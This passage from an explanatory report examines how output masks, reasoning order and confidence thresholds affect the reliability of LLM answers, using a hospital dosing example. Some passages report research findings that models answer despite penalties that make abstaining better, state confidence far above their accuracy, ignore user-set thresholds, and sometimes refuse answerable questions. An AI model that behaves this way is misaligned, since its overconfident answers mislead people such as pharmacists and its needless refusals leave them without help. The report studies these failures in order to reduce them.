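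P(correct, with mask) = P(correct, without mask) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Z is always at most 1, so the probability on the left is always at least as large as the one on the right. The proof is correct, but what it means for a hospital depends on three premises.

The prompt and the reasoning must be the same in both conditions. They are when the model finishes reasoning before the mask takes effect. They aren't when the mask also covers the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues say that the effect is then indeterminate in general. This requirement also leaves out the choice operators often face, between a prompt that asks for JSON and one that doesn't. Results from Nguyen and colleagues show that this choice can matter. On a task with the last letters of eight names, Llama 3 8B scored 2.4% when it reasoned inside enforced JSON and 28.7% when it reasoned freely and then gave an enforced answer.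 The much stronger Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.1% and 83.9%, respectively.

The rule also has to allow the correct answer. A field that accepts only numbers excludes it when the second document is missing, because the correct reply is then that the documents give no maximum for kidney impairment. A rule that the dose must be a number found in the documents fails even when both are present. They contain 4,000 but not the correct dose, 2,000, so the mask would force the wrong dose every time.

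Finally, unreadable answers have to count as wrong. Nguyen and colleagues apply this rule strictly, and it produces their most striking gains. On the school maths problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when it was only asked for JSON and 86.7% when the mask enforced it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, found that the same model wrapped all its JSON in a code fence, the marks that set off program code in a chat, and that 88.4% of the answers inside the fence were right. A line of code that strips the fence would probably have recovered almost all of the gain. Nguyen and colleagues concede that counting such outputs as failures may seem harsh, but point out that they break the requested format.

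The distortion example is consistent with the theorem. In the example the correct dose is 2,000, both first tokens are allowed, so Z₁ = 1, and stopping after "2,000" has probability 0.9, so Z₂ = 0.9. Masking raises the probability of the correct answer from 9% to 0.09/0.9 = 10%, as the theorem guarantees. It also raises the probability of 4,000 from 0.9% to 90%, which the theorem does not rule out. In selective prediction terms, coverage rises from 9.9% to 100%, while the selective error rises from 9% to 90%. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would show a small improvement, but a hospital would not want this change, because a wrong dose is worse than an unreadable reply. A person reading the unmasked outputs would probably count most of them as correct, since nearly all of those that begin with "4,000" go on to halve it.

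The theorem also casts doubt on the usual reading of Ray's calendar test. If the masked and unmasked runs had used the same prompt, and the mask had allowed every correct entry that the unmasked model wrote, masking could not have made correct entries less likely. A drop of 43.5 points on 200 requests is far too large for chance, so one of these assumptions is probably false. The mask may have required a field order or spacing style that the checker did not. The software may also have contributed, since the accuracy of one of Ray's other models changed with the program that ran it. Operators still have reason to take the result seriously, because they use whole products, faults included, and a count of valid entries would not have revealed the drop.

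Nguyen and colleagues are probably right that enforcing a format does little harm once the prompt has asked for it and the model has finished reasoning, but this doesn't mean that strict formats are harmless in general.

### Reasoning freely and constraining only the answer

Researchers on the different sides largely agree that the remedy is to let the model reason without a mask and constrain only the final answer. In one version, the model answers in ordinary prose, and then a second call to the same model or another one puts the answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues compared this with a single call on 72 combinations of model, task and format. Using two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of them and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Letting a model think in a hidden scratchpad before giving a single formatted answer raised accuracy more, by 9.2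 points on average, but worsened it in 11 combinations.

The other version needs only one call. Banerjee and colleagues tell the model to put its formula between two markers, and a program turns the mask on when the opening marker appears and off after the closing one. Across their nine models, this raised average accuracy to 37%, compared with 32% for free reasoning alone and 28% for a masked answer without reasoning. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had proposed a similar switch in January, triggered by a particular token.

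In the dosing example, the model would first write that the general maximum is 4,000 mg, that kidney impairment halves it, and that the limit is therefore 2,000 mg, and then fill in the field. By that point nearly all of the probability should be on 2,000, so the mask should distort the output very little. If everything has to fit into one JSON object, the reasoning field should at least come before the answer field.

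The guarantee then covers only the final field. The free text may contain claims from the model's memory, and the value in the field may not match that text, though Galeone and colleagues found such mismatches to be rare. The pharmacist sees only a number unless the hospital also shows the reasoning, which gives her more text to check.

### What it costs in time

Estimates of the delay vary widely. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* reports little or no slowdown, and often a speed-up. Its method works out much of the grammar in advance and guesses predictable tokens so that the model can confirm several at once. In Ray's calendar test, an entry took 1.69 seconds with the mask and 1.63 without. Galeone and colleagues measured slowdowns of 3.6 to 8.2 times on the school maths problems with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

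Galeone and colleagues' setup may explain part of the difference, because in their masked runs nothing in the prompt told the model to write JSON. Lee and colleagues left out masking without such an instruction because it produced incoherent text. In Galeone and colleagues' test, more than half of Gemma's masked outputs were exact duplicates of one another. The missing instruction probably also caused the accuracy losses they report, with only 15% to 52% of masked answers both right and readable when the models had no system prompt. An operator who uses a mask should also describe the format in the prompt.

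Reasoning first adds tokens. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the two-call version nearly doubled the number of tokens, while the one-call switch added fewer than 15. The one-call version also applies the mask only to the last few tokens, so even a slow parser delays the answer very little.

### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Nguyen and colleagues sort constraints by what they exclude. A format constraint fixes the structure of the output but allows any value in the fields. A validity constraint also excludes values that cannot be right, such as a negative dose. A reasoning constraint specifies how the model works towards its answer.

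Validity constraints gave the steadiest gains. When asked for the last letters of four names, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% with free reasoning. Requiring JSON for the answer did not change the score, but requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the four-letter rule corrected this to "oyaa". *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that rules that closely match the desired output help small models more than large ones.

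These gains depend on knowing something about the answer beforehand. The hospital could limit the dose to whole numbers from 0 to 4,000, which would block a slip such as 40,000 but still allow a mistaken 4,000. A rule can also hide errors. When a question calls for a four-letter answer, a three-letter one shows that something went wrong, but a rule that forces every answer to have four letters removes that warning.

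Constraints on reasoning have less predictable effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on maths problems, but it lowered one model's score by 6.6 points on a hard competition set. A hospital might benefit more from having the model fill in a form with fields for the general maximum dose, the adjustment for kidney impairment and the result, in that order. Software could multiply the first two and compare the product with the third. This would catch an arithmetic error, but not an adjustment the model had invented.

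A particularly useful validity constraint restricts an answer to a list, such as the drugs that a hospital stocks or the documents in the context. A program arranges the entries in a tree by their opening tokens, and at each step the model can choose only a token that continues an existing branch, so it can't produce an entry from outside the list. Tam and colleagues saw a large gain for Gemini 1.5 Flash when it had to choose among 49 diseases in JSON mode, and suspect that narrowing the choice prevented errors.

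The allowed words have to match those in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues asked models whether film reviews were positive or negative. Restricting Qwen3.5-4B to those two words barely changed its accuracy, which was 94.6% without the restriction and 94.8% with it. Accuracy fell to 85.8% when the prompt still asked for "positive" or "negative" but the mask allowed only alternatives such as "enjoyable" and "disappointing".

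Lists can also force a model into a wrong answer, as in the distortion example. Suppose a patient takes Zelorin, which is missing from the hospital's list, while Zeltapine is on it (both names are invented). Once the model writes "Zel", it can only finish with "tapine", so it outputs a correctly spelled entry from the list for the wrong drug. A list of sources has a similar weakness. If every claim must cite a document in the context, the model cannot invent a source, but when the second document is missing, it has to cite the first even for a dose it took from memory.

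Each list and each field therefore needs an entry such as "unknown" or "no source". This lets the model decline again, but it may still not do so when it should. In the earlier example with the missing document, a model allowed to answer "unknown" would still give 4,000 mg 35% of the time.

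## Abstaining below a confidence threshold

Adding "unknown" to a list of permitted answers lets a model decline, but it also requires a rule for when to decline. With a confidence threshold, the model answers "unknown" whenever its confidence is below a set level. The right level depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, where λ is the error penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

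p − λ(1 − p)

points. This beats abstaining when p is above the threshold

t = λ/(1 + λ).

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, 3 gives 75%, and 9 gives 90%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that answer from retrieved documents, uses a penalty of 4, which gives 80%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which proposes stating the threshold in the prompt, lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but by this formula the penalty should be 3.

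C. K. Chow published the general form of the rule in 1970, for pattern recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. As *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets it out, the rule depends on the ratio

(cost of rejecting − cost of being right) / (cost of being wrong − cost of being right).

The system should abstain when its chance of being wrong exceeds this ratio. With the points above, abstaining has a cost of 0, a right answer −1 and a wrong answer λ, so the ratio is 1/(1 + λ), which equals 1 − t. The general form is useful because abstaining usually has a cost too. If λ is 3 and each unanswered question means a phone call for the pharmacist, with a cost of 0.2 points, the ratio rises from 25% to 30% and the confidence threshold falls from 75% to 70%.

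Suppose pharmacists ask 100 questions and the system's confidence is calibrated, meaning answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The system is 95% confident on 50 questions, 80% confident on 30 and 40% confident on 20.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Selective error | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 | 79.5 | 20.5 | 20.5% | 59 | 18 | −105 |
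| Top 80 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 10.6% | 63 | 46 | −5 |
| Top 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 5.0% | 45 | 40 | 25 |

With λ = 3, the threshold is 75%, so the system should answer the top 80 questions. The middle 30 add only 6 points, but the last 20 would lose 28. With λ = 9, answering the middle 30 would lose points overall, so the system should answer only the top 50.

The threshold applies to each answer, while selective error is an average over all the answers given. With a threshold of 75%, selective error can therefore be below 25%, and here it is 10.6%. In the middle group, one answer in five is wrong, which the average doesn't show.

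### The coverage and error trade-off

Plotted against coverage, selective error stays at 5% up to 50% coverage, rises to 10.6% at 80%, and then climbs more steeply to 20.5% at 100%.

As the operator raises the threshold, each further abstention prevents fewer errors. In the example, withholding the 20 least certain answers prevents 12 errors, or 0.6 per abstention, and loses 8 right answers. Withholding the next 30 prevents 6 errors, or 0.2 per abstention, and loses 24 right answers. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's general version of this result, in which the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the chance of error at which the system starts to reject.

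The rule needs a value for λ, and a hospital may be unable to quantify the harm of a wrong dose. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) raise this objection in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, using the example of an autopilot that decides when to hand over to the driver. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to avoid choosing λ. The operator can cap the selective error and answer as many questions as possible, or fix the coverage and minimize the error. A hospital that tolerates 5% error would answer the top 50 questions. One whose staff can handle only 20 phone calls per 100 questions would answer 80 and accept an error of 10.6%.

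The rule also assumes that p is the true probability. If the system were 80% confident on the hardest 20 questions instead of 40%, it would answer them all despite the 75% threshold, and the score would fall from 46 to 18. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of input. A hospital could set a higher threshold for children's doses if it found the model overconfident about them.

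If the operator chooses the cut-off by testing, the score only has to rank right answers above wrong ones; it doesn't have to be a calibrated probability. For example, if every probability were halved, the score would work just as well with the cut-off at 37.5% instead of 75%. But if the middle 30 questions and the hardest 20 get the same score, no threshold can separate them.

### Where the confidence comes from

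The confidence score that takes the least computation comes from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of confidence score, including one that averages the log probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. A low probability may reflect wording rather than doubt, since the model can split its probability between "2,000 mg" and "2 g", two ways of writing the same dose.

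Token probabilities are less informative for long answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini Pro on puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, which the model often answered at length. A threshold on the answer's probability withheld 22.8% of the answers, while a threshold on agreement between samples withheld 11.7% and let through about as many errors. The two thresholds worked about equally well on short trivia answers.

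Another source is the model's own estimate. For a score called P(True), a program shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of "True" as a share of the combined probability of "True" and "False". The model can also state a percentage in words, which works even if the vendor hides the token probabilities. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to make such statements accurate. One of its rewards is

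v − (p − v)²,

where p is the stated confidence and v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given at 80% confidence earns 0.96 if right and −0.64 if wrong. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so exaggerating doesn't pay.

A model can judge its chances of success before it answers. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. On maths problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.80 on a measure that weighs both decisions equally, compared with 0.78 for a method that checks whether five full answers agree. The self-assessment took only about 151 tokens. Fine-tuning on labels alone left the models with an average of 33.7% of their original performance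 in maths and 19.9% in science, whereas reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions, preserved it. The maths labels counted a problem as solvable if one of five attempts succeeded, and a hospital would need a much stricter standard.

Agreement between samples requires more computation. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness, and checks whether the answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy turns the result into a number,

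H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the share of samples with meaning c. Suppose ten samples give "2,000 mg" five times, "2 g" twice and "4,000 mg" three times. The first two mean the same, so the shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and H is 0.61. If all ten agreed, H would be 0, the most confident value.

Entropy measures uncertainty about the question, not about the answer the system is about to give. If nine samples say 2,000 mg and one says 4,000 mg, H is 0.33 whichever answer the pharmacist receives. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid this problem by counting how many of ten extra samples match the system's answer.

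A probe is a small program that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right. Zhang and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the activations at the last token of the response, using thousands of answers already graded right or wrong. The operator needs access to the model's internals and must refit the probe whenever the model changes.

| Source of confidence | What the operator needs | Extra cost per question |
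| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | Almost none |
| Model's own estimate | A suitable prompt, plus token probabilities for P(True) | Usually one short call |
| Agreement between samples | A way to compare meanings | About ten more answers and the comparisons |
| Probe | Internal activations and many graded answers | Almost none once fitted |

Any of these scores can miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. In the dosing variant with the missing document, the model may apply the general maximum of 4,000 mg every time. All ten samples then agree, and the model will probably also rate its answer as true. A probe might catch the error, but probably only if the graded answers included similar errors.

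### Comparing methods at the same coverage

An operator can apply a threshold outside the model, after it has written an answer, or developers can train the model to decide when to say "I don't know". Published scores for the two approaches are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Of all questions, the first model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate on its most confident 5%.

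Their remedy is to compare methods at matched coverage. A trained model has a fixed coverage, so they adjust the outside threshold until it answers the same share of questions, and then compare the selective errors. They also split the error into parts. Let r₀ be the share of questions that the original model gets wrong when it answers everything. At coverage c, the selective error is

r = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis.

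G_ans measures answering ability. It is the number of wrong answers the method corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis measures distinguishing ability. It is the share of withheld questions that the original model had answered wrongly. The formula comes from taking the number of original errors, subtracting those the method corrects or withholds, and dividing by the number of questions answered.

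In the example with 100 questions, r₀ is 20.5%. Answering the top 80 withholds 20 questions, 12 of which the model would have got wrong, so G_dis is 60%. An outside threshold doesn't change the answers, so G_ans is 0 and

r = 0.205/0.8 − 0 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 10.6%.

Suppose training also corrects 4 of the remaining errors. G_ans is then 4/80, or 5%, and the selective error falls to 5.6%. Better abstention could give the same selective error without any corrections, if 16 of the 20 withheld answers were wrong instead of 12. Readers can't tell from the selective error alone which of these happened.

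### Abstention inside or outside the model

Zhang and colleagues applied this analysis to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered three sets of factual questions without documents. The main trained method was TruthRL, which gives the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B on one set of trivia questions, at a coverage of 72.7%. The selective errors for the first two thresholds are calculated from the formula.

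| Method | G_ans | G_dis | Selective error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold on token probability | 0% | 43.8% | 38.3% |
| Threshold on P(True) | 0% | 75.4% | 26.4% |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 0% | 86.8% | 22.1% |
| TruthRL | 6.1% | 86.2% | 16.2% |

The original model got about 39.8% of these questions wrong, so withholding answers at random would have given a G_dis of 39.8%. Withholding answers with low token probability did little better. One likely reason is that the model reasoned before answering, and once it had settled on an answer, it gave that answer a high probability whether or not it was right.

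Semantic entropy selected answers to withhold about as well as TruthRL did. Across all nine combinations of model and question set, G_dis averaged 84.6% for semantic entropy and 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average G_ans of 5.1%. The comparison may even overstate the quality of TruthRL's abstentions, because G_dis is based on the original model's errors. If the model learns an answer during training but still abstains, G_dis counts that false refusal as a good abstention.

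If better answers explain the advantage, a model trained only for accuracy should do equally well when a confidence threshold is applied outside the model. Zhang and colleagues built this combination and compared it with TruthRL and two other trained methods. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to say whether it is sure of each answer. UCPO is a variant of reinforcement learning that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The table gives average selective errors at the coverage of each trained method. The last two columns both use a probe as the confidence score.

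| Trained method | Its own error | Threshold on the original model | Threshold on the model trained for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The outside threshold beat R-Tuning and UCPO even without accuracy training. The result against TruthRL is closer to a tie. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the combination had lower error in 17 of 27 comparisons and was 1.5 points better on average. All of that lead came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on which the combination was 5.05 points better. It was 0.3 points worse on the other two models. The probe also had the advantage of learning from graded answers, but the combination still roughly matched TruthRL when it used semantic entropy instead.

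The stronger argument for the outside threshold is that the operator can still change it. In theory, TruthRL's reward gives similar control. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining *a*, the model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (1 + *a*)/2. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, which should lead to very different coverage. But in eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than 5 points. Llama 3.1 on the trivia questions had its highest coverage, 92.4%, with the highest reward for abstaining.

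In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues set the reward for abstaining to −1, the same as for a wrong answer, and the model answered nearly everything. Raising the reward to −0.9 sharply reduced the share of questions it answered, even though that reward corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 5%. Raising it further changed little. Training does not seem to offer a usable way to adjust how readily the model abstains, at least with this method.

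An operator can add a separate confidence threshold to a model trained to abstain, but this can only reduce the share of questions answered, because the model has produced no answers to the questions it declined. With a model not trained to abstain, a hospital could require high confidence for answers about doses and less for the pharmacy's opening hours, and change either threshold without retraining.

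A threshold kept outside the model can still stop working well when the model changes. Training for accuracy made Llama's token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy noticeably worse at separating right from wrong answers on some question sets, though a newly fitted probe still separated them well. A hospital should therefore retest its threshold after every model update. Zhang and colleagues did not test larger models or answers based on retrieved documents, so their results are only indirect evidence for a hospital's documents-only mode.

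### Guarantees from graded test questions

An operator can try several thresholds on questions with known answers and keep the one that performs best, but if the sample is small, that threshold may have done well by chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a score that ranks errors well doesn't by itself certify the error rate of the answers that pass. The operator needs a statistical bound to certify that rate.

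Suppose the hospital fixes one threshold in advance and then grades the answers that pass it. If the true selective error were 5% or more, the chance that n independent answers would all be right would be at most 0.95ⁿ. This bound is 5.1% for n = 58 and 4.8% for n = 59, so the hospital needs 59 answers without an error to show with 95% confidence that the selective error is at most 5%. If one answer is wrong, it needs 93. For a target of 1%, it needs 299 without an error. Only answered questions count, so at 50% coverage it would need about 118 test questions to get 59 answers.

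Trying several thresholds on the same questions makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, correct for this by dividing the permitted chance of failure among the thresholds. With ten thresholds and 95% confidence overall, each must pass at 99.5% confidence, which takes at least 104 answers without an error. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives a minimum of 44 answers for a threshold to pass under a looser guarantee, with ten thresholds, a 10% error target and 90% confidence.

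If several thresholds pass, Dong and Shinnou's method picks the one that answers the most questions. If none passes, it reports that the target is unattainable. The proof requires the operator to choose the candidate thresholds before seeing the graded results, but the algorithm printed in the paper tries every observed score as a threshold and leaves out the correction. A hospital should follow the proof and use the exact bound, which requires 59 error-free answers, rather than the simpler Hoeffding bound, which would require 600.

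Geifman and El-Yaniv had applied this kind of guarantee to deep neural networks for image classification in 2017. Their algorithm sorts graded examples by confidence and searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range, computing an exact bound on the error rate at each step. In one test, a classifier named five possible labels for each image and was counted as right if one of them was correct. With a target of 2% error at 99.9% confidence, it answered 59% of new images, with an error rate of 1.9%.

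Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that this search may miss a threshold that meets the target, because selective error does not always fall as the threshold rises. If raising the threshold withholds only correct answers, the share of wrong answers among the rest increases. But the algorithm also reports the bound for the threshold it chose, and the proof covers that bound, so an operator can check whether the bound meets the target.

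### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods use graded examples to set a cut-off with a guarantee that holds whatever the distribution of questions. In Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' version, the system chooses the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of graded questions, including those on which the system abstains, and α is the target. With α = 5%, 19 questions without a wrong answer are enough.

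The number is lower than 59 partly because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of graded questions the hospital might have drawn, so a particular set may produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also test stricter versions that hold with 95% confidence.

In both versions, α limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of those answered. A system that answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong meets a 5% target, yet a quarter of the answers that reach the pharmacist are wrong. α is defined this way because the standard proof relies on the fact that withholding an answer can never increase the number of wrong answers given. Withholding a correct answer can, however, increase the share of given answers that are wrong, called the selective error. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that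 the standard theorem can't be applied directly to selective error for this reason. A hospital comparing products needs to know which of the two error rates a vendor means.

No confidence score can make a weak model accurate if the model must answer every question. In the example with 100 questions, the model would get 20.5 wrong, so limiting wrong answers to 5 means withholding at least 15.5 answers, even if the system could identify every error. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a lower bound on abstention that holds for any distribution and describes cases in which certification is impossible.

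### Deleting doubtful claims

Withholding a long answer because of one doubtful sentence wastes the rest. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a system that deletes only the doubtful claims. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. The system scores each claim based on how many of five further answers also contain it, deletes those that score below a cut-off, and has GPT-4 merge the others into a new text.

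To set the cut-off, the researchers graded the claims in 50 answers by hand and found, for each answer, the lowest cut-off that left only true claims. For a target of 80%, the system uses the 41st lowest of these 50 values, since 0.8 × 51 rounds up to 41. The guarantee is that at least 80% of future answers will contain no false claim, on average over possible sets of graded answers.

On short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, while the system kept around half of the claims. In one biography of a Canadian journalist, it deleted the date of birth and the award nominations but kept the career. On real search questions, the share rose by about 15 points, and the system deleted about a quarter of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split the 50 answers into halves, set the cut-off on one half and tested it on the other. The results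 had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Part of this variation is chance, because each test used only 25 answers, but it is still a reason to grade more than 50.

Deleting claims is risky in answers about doses. Suppose the model writes that the adult maximum is 4,000 mg a day and that kidney impairment halves it. If the second claim gets a low score, the system deletes it, and the pharmacist sees only the general maximum. Every remaining claim is true, so the answer satisfies the guarantee, as an empty answer would.

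Claims may also depend on one another, as the steps of a calculation do. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) aims to keep sets of claims that are coherent as well as true. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that using a language model to repair the remaining text can introduce new false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof assumes that the merging step neither adds nor removes claims. The hospital could avoid that risk by listing the surviving claims, with a note that the system has removed others.

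### The assumption behind the guarantees

All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the graded ones. The technical condition is usually exchangeability, which means the order of the questions carries no information, as if someone had shuffled the graded and future questions together. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) notes that a change in how users phrase their questions, or in the model that writes the answers, can break this condition. If the hospital graded only questions about adults, it has no guarantee for children, and the confidence scores may also be unreliable on new kinds of question.

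Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers the average error rate, not the rate for each type of question. In the earlier example, the top 80 answers have an error rate of 10.6%, but the middle 30 have an error rate of 20%. To certify an error rate of at most 5% for kidney patients, the hospital would need at least 59 error-free answers about them.

The guarantee also depends on who grades the answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked automatic graders by hand on 100 of the long answers to the puzzles. A standard measure of word overlap made 45 mistakes, and a language model made 4. They conclude that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the rate calculated from the language model's grades. For a hospital that wants to certify a 5% error rate, that margin is as large as the limit itself, so a pharmacist should grade the test answers.

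## Letting the user set the threshold

How much a wrong answer matters depends on the question, and the person asking often knows this best. An operator who sets one threshold for everybody ignores this. A pharmacist might accept 70% confidence about the colour of a tablet she can look at herself, but want 95% for a child's maximum dose.

Three designs could let the user set the threshold. The product can state the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer, which is by far the easiest design to build but works worst. It can instead have the model report its confidence with each answer and use software to withhold answers whose confidence is below the threshold. Or a developer can train the model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states.

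### Penalties in the prompt

Some prompts state only the error penalty λ, and the model has to work out the threshold λ/(1 + λ). Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* by giving multiple-choice questions to six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the most extreme setting, a wrong answer lost a point and both a right answer and a refusal scored zero, so answering could never score higher than refusing. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models still refused only 6% to 42% of the time.

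The models could handle the payoffs on their own. When the researchers replaced the science question with a gamble on one of four boxes, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. Wu and colleagues suspect that models struggle to combine three skills: answering, judging their confidence and weighing the payoffs. So they split the task into three calls, one for each skill. With 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 8, which sets the threshold at 89%, this raised the average score on GPQA from −3.47 to −1.31 points per question, still below the 0 that refusing every question would have scored. Putting the same three steps into a single prompt barely helped.

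Newer models were no better at adjusting to penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. The test, RiskEval, used school maths problems, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions, and asked each model to state its confidence as a number. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but the rate at which models abstained barely changed as the penalty rose. Telling them to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

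The researchers then applied the threshold outside the model, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached λ/(1 + λ). The table gives results on HLE for penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, which makes them comparable across penalties. The last row is calculated from the individual results.

| Model | Model decides | Outside rule decides |
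| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking version | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Average of all ten models | −0.73 | −0.19 |

The same stated confidence led to much better decisions when software applied the threshold. But every score in the last column is still below 0, the score a system would get by never answering. The stated confidence was far too high. Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 89% and differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points. On GPQA, where the models were more accurate, applying the threshold in software improved all ten scores, and nine of them were above 0 on average across all penalties.

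*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports the same rigidity in 11 leading models of the time. At penalties from 1 to 100, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

### Thresholds in the prompt

If the prompt states the confidence threshold, the model doesn't have to calculate it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes this, and the four frontier models it tested abstained more as the threshold rose.

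The most favourable evidence comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o and three other models factual questions with four options. They told each model to estimate its chance of being right, without writing it down, and to pass the question to an "oracle" if that chance fell below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Both the threshold and the model's confidence, which they had measured beforehand, strongly predicted whether it abstained. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 27B, they shifted the model's internal activity towards patterns typical of high or low confidence. The abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5% depending on the shift, which is good evidence that confidence influences the decision to abstain.

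A model should also answer when its confidence meets the user's threshold and abstain otherwise, and the same models do less well at this. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of these questions at a threshold of 10%. If exactly one of four options is right, the most likely option has at least a 25% chance, so a model that followed the threshold would never abstain at 10%. Abstention also depended on the prompt's wording. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o left Gemma abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

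Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions and found that the prompt's wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by only 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

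Some decisions were also inconsistent. In one version, on 40% of the questions, the model declined to answer at some threshold but answered at a higher one. A pharmacist who raised the threshold to be safer could get an answer that the system had just withheld.

These small models largely ignored the threshold even when they didn't have to estimate their own confidence. Moon gave them the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but when they had to answer the questions themselves, their abstention rate still rose by less than 4 points between thresholds of 50% and 90%. Moon did not test frontier models, which may well compare numbers more reliably.

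### A reward for reported confidence

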